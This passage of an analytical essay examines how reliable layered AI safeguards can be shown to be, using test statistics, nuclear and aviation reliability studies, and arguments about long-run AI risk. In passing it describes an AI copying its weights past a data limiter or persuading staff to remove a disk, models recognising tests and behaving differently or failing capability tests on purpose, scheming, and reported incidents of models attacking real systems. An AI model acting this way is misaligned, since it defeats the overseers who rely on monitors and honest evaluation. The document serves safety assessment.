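Any one of these shared weaknesses can defeat the whole stack, so each is in series with all the layers that depend on it. An attacker, or an AI system working against its safeguards, would look for them.

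Suppose the layers would all fail by coincidence 1 time in a million. Suppose also that the chance of a shared fault defeating them all is 1 in 2,000 for the code, 1 in 10,000 for the cluster, 1 in 1,000 for the team and 1 in 500 for the model family. These made-up risks add up to about 1 in 280. Another layer with the same four dependencies would barely reduce the total. If the company could remove the model family's contribution by using a monitor with different blind spots, the total would fall to about 1 in 625, and the team would be the largest remaining risk.

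Some shared parts do no harm. If the monitors and the AI system share a power supply, a power cut that stops the monitors also stops the system. But if a backup generator restarted the AI system before the monitors, the same power cut would become a common-cause failure.

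## How much reliability can be shown in advance

Working out what the protections in a stack have in common is difficult, so the company might instead test the whole stack at once. Staff would stage dangerous acts and count how many got past every layer. If none did, they could say that the stack is not terrible, but they would need many trials to say much more.

### What a run of successes supports

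Suppose the stack fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.01, for example, it passes 300 trials only about 5% of the time. A company that has seen 300 successes can therefore reject the idea that p is 0.01 or more, with what statisticians call 95% confidence. The highest value of p that it cannot reject is the solution of

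(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a method succeeds in all of n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 successes without a failure support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000, and 30,000 support a claim of at most 1 in 10,000. A single failure among the trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

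The same rule applies to operating time. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the strictest figure in IEC 61508, a system would have to run for about 3 billion hours (342,000 years) without failing. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 342 years.

The trials support 3/n as an upper bound on p, not as an estimate of it. A relay that fails 1 time in a million and a relay that never fails would both almost certainly pass 3,000 trials.

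### Testing software that lives depend on

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered how long it would take to test software that flies aircraft or shuts down reactors. If a system is allowed only a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

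Testers normally fix the bugs they find, and Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the resulting improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs reduced one program's failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because a bug that adds so little to the failure probability almost never causes a failure.

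Redundant programs don't solve the problem either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two of them would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still have a better than 90% chance of showing no joint failures. The testers might then conclude that the versions were independent, when joint failures were a thousand times as frequent as independence would predict.

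Testing can show high reliability much faster for devices that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, testing for Butler and Finelli's target takes only 16 days on average to reach the first failure. They warned that few real-time systems are like this, but the company's power switch is. At one trial a second, the company's technicians could run 30,000 trials in a little over eight hours, if the switch's contacts survived the wear.

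The person at the alert desk is slower. At five minutes each, 30,000 staged alerts would take 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work, and the person might learn to recognise which alerts are staged.

### What earlier knowledge can add

Testers usually know something about a system before the first trial. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also published in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much this knowledge can add. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and adjusts it as evidence arrives.

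If the tester starts with no opinion and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t ÷ (t + s).

A system that has survived 1,000 hours therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about a 1 in a million chance of surviving the next billion. A tester can be confident of a billion hours after a 1,000-hour test only if they were nearly that confident beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of this confidence, including good development methods, experience with similar products and formal proof, and concluded that none could justify claims at that level.

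Twenty-one years later, Littlewood and Strigini were more hopeful about a different belief, that a piece of software contains no dangerous fault at all. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), they and Rushby noticed that people who certify aircraft software spend most of their effort reading requirements and code, and do not expect to find any faults by that stage. The most critical software has to meet 71 objectives and the least critical of four levels only 26, yet none of this work measures a failure rate. They explain that it instead builds confidence that the software has no dangerous faults.

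Let c be that confidence, as a probability, and let q be the chance of failure per flight if there is a fault after all. The chance of getting through n flights is then

c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The first term does not shrink as the number of flights grows. If c is 0.99, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing. By contrast, software known to fail on 1 flight in 1,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 flights without a failure.

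This makes a high claim much easier to reach, but only for someone who can defend the 99%. To support such a figure, Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail, and counting the systems in service that have never failed. Their proposal was a plan for research, and they acknowledged weaknesses in both methods. A certifier's 99% may only reflect a feeling that the work was done well.

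### When the argument may be wrong

Any figure that comes from an argument depends on the argument being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined reports that put the risk of some catastrophe at, say, 1 in a billion. Such a figure is really the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

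Suppose the calculated risk of catastrophe from some AI system is 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind this figure contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it does, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the calculated risk. Reducing the calculated risk to 1 in a trillion would make practically no difference to the total.

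Ord and colleagues use lower probabilities in their own example, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and, if there is one, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is still just over 1 in a million.

Error rates in science and medicine give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. One study of biomedical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the right dose. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Risk analysts may well be more careful than hospital staff, but their error rate is probably not a million times lower.

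Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent safety argument helps, even though the chance of a flaw is never zero. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk when both are flawed is still 1 in 100, that case's contribution to the total risk falls to 1 in 100 million. Independent arguments are hard to find, however. Two arguments for an AI system's safety that both assume it behaves the same in tests as in use will both fail if that assumption is false.

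The least certain number in the formula is the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed. Many flaws are harmless, such as a rounding error that doesn't affect the conclusion, and someone who knows little about the system can only guess how many of the others would lead to disaster. The formula therefore can't give an exact minimum risk, but it does show that an assessor who claims a risk of 1 in a billion must be almost certain that the argument is sound, or that the system would be safe even if it weren't.

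### One complex channel and one simple one

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one depends on about 100,000 lines of software, and the station's assessors required it to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and far simpler. The assessors could not multiply the two failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail, because a demand that is hard for one system may also be hard for the other.

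Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found something else to multiply. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Instead of the chance that B fails on a given demand, they use the chance that B contains any fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The reactor stays on when it should shut down only if A and B both fail.
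2. B can fail only if it contains a fault. To be cautious, assume that a faulty B fails every time A does.
3. The pair then fails exactly when A fails and B contains a fault.
4. B either contains a fault or it doesn't, and this is the same for every demand. A hard demand that defeats A does not make a fault in B any more likely.

The chance that the pair fails on a demand is therefore at most

p_A × p_B,

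where p_A is A's probability of failure on demand and p_B is the probability that B contains a fault. If A fails 1 time in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is faulty, the pair fails at most 1 time in 100,000. Nobody has to measure how often the two fail together, which is the quantity that Butler and Finelli showed to be out of reach.

The result needs several conditions:

- **Either channel has to be enough.** Each must be able to make the system safe alone, with as little machinery as possible connecting them. Any part they share needs its own place in the calculation.
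- **B has to be simple enough for "no faults" to be believable.** If a test or a proof attempt turns up a fault, the claim is gone. Littlewood and Rushby say that the channel must then be replaced entirely.
- **"No faults" has to refer to the danger itself.** A proof that B meets its specification is good evidence, but B can still fail if the specification is wrong.
- **The estimate of p_A has to come from realistic demands.** Tests must choose their cases with the same probabilities as real use, and someone must be able to tell reliably whether A responded correctly.

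Their calculation leaves out worn or broken hardware, which they consider a smaller risk that is easy to add.

An AI company could use this approach against some harms. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a simple device that limits how much data leaves the building each day could stop the AI system from copying itself out over the network. If the monitor misses 1 such attempt in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the limiter has a fault, the two together miss at most 1 in 100,000. The limiter would not stop a short message that persuades an employee to carry out a disk. Nobody knows how to build a simple second channel for most of the harms people fear from AI, because a device has to understand a great deal to recognise them.

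Multiplying p_A by p_B is valid for their true values, but assessors do not know these, and their uncertainty about one may be correlated with their uncertainty about the other. For example, an assessor may be unsure whether the firm that built both channels is careful. If it is careful, p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.001. If it is careless, p_A is 0.0019 and p_B is 0.019. If the two cases are equally likely, the averages are 0.001 and 0.01, which multiply to 1 in 100,000. But averaging the products of the two cases gives about 1.8 in 100,000, because p_A and p_B are both higher if the firm is careless.

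Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for linked doubts is a worry about something that both channels share, such as a misunderstood requirement. They suggest setting aside a probability C that such a flaw exists and assuming that the system then always fails. The claim becomes

C + p_A × p_B,

and C does the same work as the shared term in the beta-factor model. They think that C could plausibly be as low as 1 in 10 million, but recommend 1 in 100,000 so that it also absorbs any links they have overlooked. With p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the pair's claimed failure probability is then 1 in 50,000. A second channel a hundred times more likely to be free of faults would improve this only to about 1 in 99,000.

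Later work has not removed the difficulty. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the method to a "quasi-perfect" second channel. They assumed that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels would not be independent.

### The limits that regulators set

Some standards and regulators cap the reliability that anyone may claim, even if a calculation gives a better figure. IEC 61508 allows no claim better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation is stricter about software. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), gives 1 failure in 10,000 demands as the best figure that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. It adds that without a robust justification, the claim should be no better than about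 3 failures in 10 demands.

The cap of 1 in 10,000 is close to what testing can support. ONR normally expects 95% to 99% confidence in such figures. By the 3/n rule, showing 1 in 10,000 with that confidence takes 30,000 to 46,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby also consider testing feasible down to about 1 in 10,000. For faults that two channels might share, they report a recommended limit of 1 in 100,000 in British civil nuclear power, which they also suggest for C.

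ONR's guidance tells inspectors to be wary when an operator bases a strong claim on several modest computer-based systems that each take credit for a little risk reduction, because it is hard to tell whether their software shares a fault. Unless these systems meet the full requirements for safety systems, the claim for all of them together should be no better than about 1 in 10. An inspector who followed this guidance would give Dung and Mai's ten techniques together about as much credit as one technique.

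ONR also lets the operator of a complex control system assume 0.5 failures a year if the system has run for two years without failing and nobody can predict its behaviour from its parts. The 3/n rule would give a higher figure, 1.5 a year at 95% confidence. A system that failed 0.5 times a year would have a 37% chance of running for two years without a failure. ONR accepts the lower figure partly because further operation would soon show if it was much too low, and partly because it pushes designers to put their main protection elsewhere.

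None of these caps measures how often systems fail. ONR acknowledges this by allowing that better software engineering might one day justify a figure lower than 1 in 10,000.

### What aviation achieved before anyone could show it

Airliners are the best evidence that a system can be much more reliable than anyone could demonstrate when it entered service. Regulators require that no catastrophic failure condition be expected in the whole life of all aircraft of one type, which engineers usually take to mean a rate below one per billion flight hours. Rushby and colleagues estimate that an aircraft type makes about 1,000 test flights before certification. By the 3/n rule, these would support a claim of no better than 3 failures per 1,000 flights, which is far short of what regulators require.

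By 2014 the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights. Littlewood and Rushby wrote in 2012 that Airbus flight controls had apparently never failed critically in the parts where separately designed channels back each other up. If none of those 62 million flights ended in a catastrophe caused by the flight-control software, the record supports a claim of at most about one such catastrophe in 20 million flights, which is roughly 60,000 times stricter than the test flights could support. Fixes and updates may have improved the software, but most of the difference comes from having more evidence, so the first aircraft in service were probably already far safer than their tests could show.

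Even this record does not demonstrate the official target. If an average flight lasts two hours, 62 million flights support a claim of about one catastrophe in 40 million hours, which is about 24 times the target rate of one in a billion.

Rushby and colleagues think certification works in stages. Before an aircraft type enters service, certifiers need to be confident only about the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months or so. If those flights go well, they become evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger. With c at 0.99 and 1,000 flights without a failure, the chance of completing the next 10,000 without a failure is at least 99.3%, whatever the value of q. Once those are complete, the same calculation applies to the next 110,000.

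Certified aircraft have also had serious flaws in their flight-control software. In 2008 an Airbus A330 pitched down violently off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. Its software had mishandled false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow, and there was no separately designed backup for that software. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a new control function pushed the nose down because of wrong readings from a single sensor. The A320 had been in service for decades before a software update introduced the weakness behind the 2025 recall, so tens of millions of flights with earlier versions were only indirect evidence about the updated version.

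Staged confidence is hard to transfer to AI for the same reason. An AI company may replace its model within months, and each new model starts with a short record. Staging also requires failures that people can survive and learn from, as when an airline loses one aircraft and can ground the others. If Cappelen and colleagues are right that the harm from an AI failure may have no upper limit, the first failure could leave nobody able to learn from it.

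### What AI developers claim

Developers of the most capable AI models mostly state their conclusions about risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 called that risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and in 2026 the company also called the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low". A reader could take these words to mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and the difference matters a great deal if millions of lives might be at stake.

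Anthropic understandably gives no number. Given the mistakes the company found in its own processes, a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw looks optimistic. The risk if the argument does have such a flaw may still be small. But nobody has the data to multiply these two probabilities into an overall risk, so a figure such as 1 in 10 million would be a guess.

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a different kind of argument, based on what a model cannot do. They published five tests of whether a model could get round oversight and eleven of how well it understood its own situation. A model would need both abilities for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers do not share. They argued that a model that fails these tests is "almost certainly" incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, and they found no worrying levels of either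 ability in the models of the time.

The argument that a model is unable to scheme does not depend on the failure rate of any safeguard. Like the claim that a simple channel contains no faults, it concerns the system as a whole, because a model that is unable to scheme will not do so on any occasion. The argument will stop working as models improve, because they will start to pass the tests for this ability, and a model clever enough to scheme might fail them on purpose. Developers will then have to argue that a capable model is well-behaved or that their safeguards hold, and the limits on testing apply to both claims.

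OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) is about models still in training. Such a model changes with every weight update, so last week's successful tests are indirect evidence about this week's model. The A320's early flights were likewise indirect evidence about its later software.

Customers have even less evidence of a model's reliability than developers do. Barrett and colleagues say that a firm that wants to build a leading model into its own product would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, much as an aircraft maker relies on documents from its engine supplier. Developers do not currently provide one. Barrett and colleagues had to start from the case that Google DeepMind had published when they wrote one for the fictional robotics company in their trial. They also say that going from everyday reliability to that of aviation requires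 a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

### Why tests may not represent use

The 3/n rule assumes that trials resemble real use. For most AI systems, this assumption fails in several ways, each of which makes the effective number of trials smaller than the actual number.

Trials may be too similar to count as independent. If a company generates 10,000 test prompts by filling names and dates into 50 templates, the model may pass or fail all the prompts from one template together. In the worst case, the company has run only 50 independent trials, and success in all of them supports a failure rate of at most 6%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent trials would support.

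The grader may miss failures. If a person or program that marks the answers overlooks a share m of the dangerous ones, the limit rises from 3/n to

3 ÷ (n(1 − m)).

If a grader misses half of the failures, the upper limit that trials can place on the failure rate doubles. If no grader would recognise the worst failures, the miss rate m is 1 for them, and no number of trials would reveal them.

The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at it. The ability alone does no harm, but if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise count as trials. A model can also mistake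 real use for a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Claude models attacked real systems in an environment that their instructions described as a simulation.

A random sample of ordinary use is much less informative when there are attackers. Suppose 1 message in 100 million contains a trick that defeats the monitor. A test of 30,000 ordinary messages would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who found the trick could include it in every message. The same is true if the AI system itself looks for such tricks. Deliberate attacks by hired testers are better evidence, but if ten skilled people find nothing in a month, we can't calculate a value of n from that result.

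Finally, perhaps nobody knows what "real use" will be. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that evaluating its risks is intractable. She recommends borrowing an idea from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a car, these might be certain roads, speeds and weather, and the makers can then test it in those conditions and stop it from driving in any others.

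An AI system that only sorts one company's invoices could have such a description. Staff could draw 30,000 invoices at random from the company's files and check the system's results by hand. If they found no serious errors, they could support a claim of at most 1 serious error in 10,000 invoices. The claim would hold as long as the model, its instructions and the kinds of invoices it received stayed the same. It would no longer hold if a supplier started hiding instructions to the model in the small print.

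## Small risks over long periods

A company that sorts invoices might accept a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne need a much higher standard because they ask whether people could keep extremely powerful AI under control for thousands of years. Over such a period, even a small yearly risk of destruction adds up, so the techniques that control AI would have to be nearly perfect. They call this the Perfection Barrier. For this reason, and because they claim that safety techniques depend on fallible bottlenecks, they think oversight is unlikely to save humanity.

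### How yearly risks add up

If the chance of disaster is r in every year, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next, the chance of getting through T years is

(1 − r)ᵀ.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 1,000 years without disaster | Chance of 3,000 years without disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 99.7% |

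For a 99% chance of lasting 3,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 300,000. A failure floor well below this demanding standard would not matter over this period. Nobody could show from experience alone that the world met the standard, since by the 3/n rule that would take about 900,000 years without a disaster.

The same arithmetic applies to many AI systems running at once. If 1,000 data centres each have a 1 in a million chance per year of causing a disaster, and their failures are independent, the yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000. Cappelen and colleagues say that small risks accumulate if they are "not perfectly correlated". If the data centres could only fail together, the yearly risk would stay at 1 in a million. Shared causes of failure therefore reduce the overall risk when every system has to work safely, though they increase it when safety layers are meant to back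 each other up.

Risk that builds up slowly is also hard to regulate. In the symposium on *AI Survival Stories*, Vredenburgh pointed out that a rule against policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm might never apply, because no single year of AI development would obviously break it. Cappelen and colleagues replied that each year's development also makes later development harder to stop, and that a regulator should count this effect.

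*A Climb to Armageddon?* introduced the Perfection Barrier as a point about the difficulty of precision. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare safety to darts. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the board can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Doing damage doesn't require this precision, so they expect danger to grow faster than safety.

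The comparison suits a person who has one throw. A player who hits the bullseye 1 time in 10, and needs to hit it only once, has a 90% chance of success with 22 independent throws, 99% with 44, and 99.9% with 66. Each additional nine of reliability takes another 22 throws, rather than ten times as many. Layers of protection add reliability in the same way when their failures are independent. Safety can also be an easier target than the comparison suggests, since the most likely failures of a fail-safe switch, for example, are harmless.

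### When the total stays bounded

The table assumes that the yearly risk never changes. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the risks add up to

0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + … = 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.1,

so the chance that a disaster ever happens cannot exceed 10%. The exact figure is about 9.5%.

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) worked out when something can have a positive chance of lasting forever. He describes a falling risk by its "years at risk", the number of years at the starting risk that would be as dangerous as the infinite future. A risk that falls by a tenth each year has ten years at risk.

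Even if the yearly risk approaches zero, disaster is eventually certain if the risk falls too slowly. This happens if the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, because the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. However, the chance of surviving the first 1,000 years is still about 93%, and it would take around 10³⁰ years to fall to 50%.

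Eubanks also shows that permanent survival can require little redundancy. In his example, someone keeps data on hard drives, adds one drive a year and replaces any that break. If each drive has a 50% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the data has about a 29% chance of lasting forever. But if an event that destroys every copy, such as a comet strike, has any constant chance of happening each year, the chance of lasting forever is zero.

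A small constant risk matters even after a long period of improvement. Suppose the annual risk falls by a tenth each year for 50 years and then stays at about 1 in 19,000 a year. The total risk over the next 3,000 years would be about 14%, which is higher than the total over the 50 years of decline.

The table can also be too gloomy if the yearly risk is constant but unknown. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 19 in 10,000, so that it averages 1 in 1,000. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then

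½ × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ + ½ × 0.9981¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 53%,

compared with 37% for a known risk of 1 in 1,000. Over 3,000 years, the difference is 37% to 5%. Uncertainty always has this effect, because the formula for survival curves upward as r changes, so the safer possibility adds more to the average than the more dangerous one takes away. It doesn't make next year any safer, though.

The yearly risk might also rise. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which a number of actors could each use a technology that would end it. With a constant number of actors, the civilisation might have an even chance of lasting 600 years. If the number grew by 1% a year, that time would fall to about 190 years.

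Economists disagree about whether the yearly risk will rise or fall. In one scenario of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI runs the world without reducing the risk of extinction, and the yearly risk is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. With steady economic growth, the risk rises by the same amount every year. If it started at 0.01% and rose by 0.01 percentage points a year, the chance of surviving a century would be about 60%, compared with 99% if it stayed at 0.01%. A second version puts an upper limit on the yearly risk, but the chance of surviving indefinitely would still be zero if the risk stayed near that limit.

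By contrast, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if a dangerous technology already exists, further development can reduce the total risk. It can produce technical solutions sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. For example, if the yearly risk is 1% until someone finds a solution, finding it in 10 years instead of 50 reduces the total risk from about 39% to about 10%. The two models make opposite assumptions about how growth affects risk, and modeling alone cannot establish which assumption is right for AI.

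### Uneven progress

Cappelen and colleagues expect an optimist to answer that more capable AI will help people make AI safer, so the risk will fall over time. They call their reply Equilibrium Fluctuation. Danger and safety increase at uneven rates, and sometimes a new capability will appear that existing safeguards can't handle. Even if safety is ahead most of the time, the periods when it is behind could add up to a high chance of destruction. The 2024 paper compares this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger, where Luthor needs to win only once even if Superman is usually ahead.

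Unevenness alone does not add risk. Suppose nine years in every ten are safe and the tenth carries a 1% risk. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then about 37%, almost the same as with a steady yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. If each dangerous year were a tenth less risky than the previous one, the total risk would stay below 10%, as it would without the safe years in between. Equilibrium Fluctuation therefore leads to near-certain destruction only if the dangerous intervals don't become milder or rarer fast enough.

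In a simple model, the chance of eventual disaster depends heavily on whether safety gains on danger on average. Suppose safety starts ten steps ahead. In each period the lead grows by one step with probability p and otherwise shrinks by one step, and disaster happens if the lead ever reaches zero. If p is more than a half, the chance that disaster ever happens is ((1 − p) ÷ p)¹⁰.

| Chance that safety gains in each period | Chance that the lead ever runs out |
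|---|---|
| 50% | Certain |
| 51% | 67% |
| 55% | 13% |
| 60% | 2% |

The 2024 paper describes the first row, where the two sides are evenly matched. Even there, the lead would have about a 25% chance of surviving 1,000 periods. In the other rows, safety gains slightly more often than it loses, and the lead may last forever. In the model, the steps stay the same size. If they grew as AI became more powerful, as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne expect, safety would need a larger advantage.

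Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also suggest that safety might not keep gaining, because developers who have a safe system will try to make it more powerful, perhaps by trading a little control for a lot of power. In the model, people would give up some of the lead whenever it grew comfortable, which would pull p back toward 50%. This argument depends on how developers behave, which a ban or a strict regulator could change.

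To judge whether risk will fall or keep accumulating, researchers would want to know how long it takes to find a working safeguard after each new dangerous capability appears, and how much harm AI systems do or attempt in the meantime. The optimist's sum would look realistic if the harm in these gaps shrank by a steady proportion each time, but the risks would accumulate if each new generation of models opened a gap as dangerous as the last. Cappelen and colleagues suggest one such test, which is to use the track record of "scalable oversight", in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, to help estimate its chance of future success.

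The evidence would have to cover total harm, not harm per system. If incidents per system fell by a tenth each year while the number of systems grew by a fifth, total incidents would still rise by 8% a year. Minor incidents are common enough to measure a trend, and a fall from 100 a year to 59 over five years would be hard to attribute to chance. But disasters may have different causes from minor incidents, and five years of decline wouldn't show that the decline will last for centuries.

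### An argument against safety measures

If failure is inevitable, delaying it might make it worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so the fall could kill her instead of breaking bones.

The argument about AI has four premises:

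1. **Certain Failure.** A safety failure will occur.
2. **Getting Worse.** The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the world is expected to be.
3. **Comparison.** With safety measures, AI is expected to be more powerful when it first fails than it would be without them.
4. **Common Decency.** People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to reject a premise. They also say the argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not obviously help surgical instruments become more dangerous. The argument also would not apply to a lasting ban on more powerful AI, since AI would then be no more powerful when it first failed.

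Only the first premise concerns how likely failure is, and it requires the yearly risks to add up without limit. A floor under the yearly risk would guarantee that, but so would a risk that fell slowly enough, like the one that shrank from 1% to a half and then a third of 1%. Certain Failure could therefore be true even without a failure floor. With a floor of 1 in a billion a year, failure would be certain eventually but would take a billion years on average.

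The argument can hold even if failure is not certain. Suppose that AI would certainly fail and kill 10,000 people without a safety measure, but that with the measure any failure would come later and kill ten million. The measure would reduce expected deaths only if it brought the chance of failure below 1 in 1,000. If the later failure would kill 20,000, the measure would only have to bring the chance below a half. Whether failure is certain therefore matters less than how fast the damage grows compared with how much the risk falls.

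### Three replies and their answers

Optimists reject Certain Failure, so they have to claim that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Showing that safety measures make disasters rarer is not enough, because on this argument rarer disasters come later and so are worse. Cappelen and colleagues answer the optimists with the fallible bottlenecks, the Perfection Barrier and Equilibrium Fluctuation.

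A failure floor does matter here, because any floor would eventually stop safety from keeping pace with damage that grew without limit.

Holists say that the first failure is the wrong thing to look at, and their reply comes in three forms:

- **Learning.** A more serious first failure may teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their argument applies again to every later climb, and that organisations may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. They admit that they have no knock-down argument against someone who thinks a serious failure would end all climbing for good.
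- **Benefits.** AI may do enough good to outweigh a final catastrophe. They answer that every possible benefit has a possible harm to set against it, such as a cure for cancer and a new virus.
- **No return.** If a catastrophe is coming anyway, people should prevent the smaller disasters on the way. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack worse, but it is plainly right. They answer that nobody can be sure of an AI catastrophe, and that preventing small disasters might attract money to AI and bring the catastrophe forward. They concede that the balance here is complicated.

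Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as an antiviral for a virus that an AI system is about to spread. But they argue that mitigating a final catastrophe depends on the same fallible bottlenecks as preventing one, including human oversight, regulation and physical fail-safes. They also think that undoing damage takes even more precision than preventing it, just as undoing the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond is harder than not throwing it.

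Mitigation and prevention may both depend on people, but on different people. A doctor can hand out an antiviral even if the person at the company's alert desk misread an alert. The objection is therefore much stronger if both need the same regulator or computer network to work.

Cappelen and colleagues add that mitigation might change when failures happen. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of years before failure, so that a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If mitigation made the failure equally likely to happen in year 5 or year 15, the average date would be the same, but the expected damage would be (25 + 225) ÷ 2, or 125 units. They grant that some measures avoid the problem. Handles fixed to the cliff would make a fall less likely and let the climber slow her fall if she slipped, so she might be better off even though she climbs higher.

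### Failures that people survive

When people can recover from failures, Getting Worse seems to be the weakest premise. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI causes a disaster every year, killing 10,000 people in the first year, 20,000 in the second, and so on up to 100,000 in the tenth. With the measure, disasters happen only in years 5 and 10, killing 50,000 and 100,000. The measure makes the first disaster five times worse, which is consistent with the Comparison premise. But it reduces total deaths over the ten years from 550,000 to 150,000, so the outcome is better even though the AI is more powerful when it first fails. This example has the same structure as the village example but doesn't require a final catastrophe.

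Learning can tip the result back in favour of the argument, because people without the safety measure learn their lesson earlier and more cheaply. If the first disaster taught them to prevent all later ones, withholding the measure would cost 10,000 lives and providing it would cost 50,000. If the lesson prevented only a share L of later deaths, the totals, in thousands, would be

10 + 540(1 − L) without the measure and 50 + 100(1 − L) with it.

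Withholding the measure is then better only if L is above about 91%. These numbers are made up, but they show how effective a lesson has to be to justify allowing preventable disasters.

Accidents have only sometimes led people to restrict a technology. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and that the Three Mile Island meltdown in 1979 made nuclear reactors harder to build even though it hurt nobody. Yet air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and there is no general ban on cars or on the sources of air pollution. They add that no accident has yet taught people to restrain a technology for a thousand years.

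They also describe a hypothetical case in which a safety measure prevents people from learning from an accident. In 2030, a safeguard stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets around the safeguard and destroys humanity. But they accept that a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban. If so, a safeguard that stopped the attack and left a clear public record of it could save the city while still letting people learn from the attempt. They couldn't learn from it if a company hid it, so the case may support reporting near misses more than it supports weaker safeguards.

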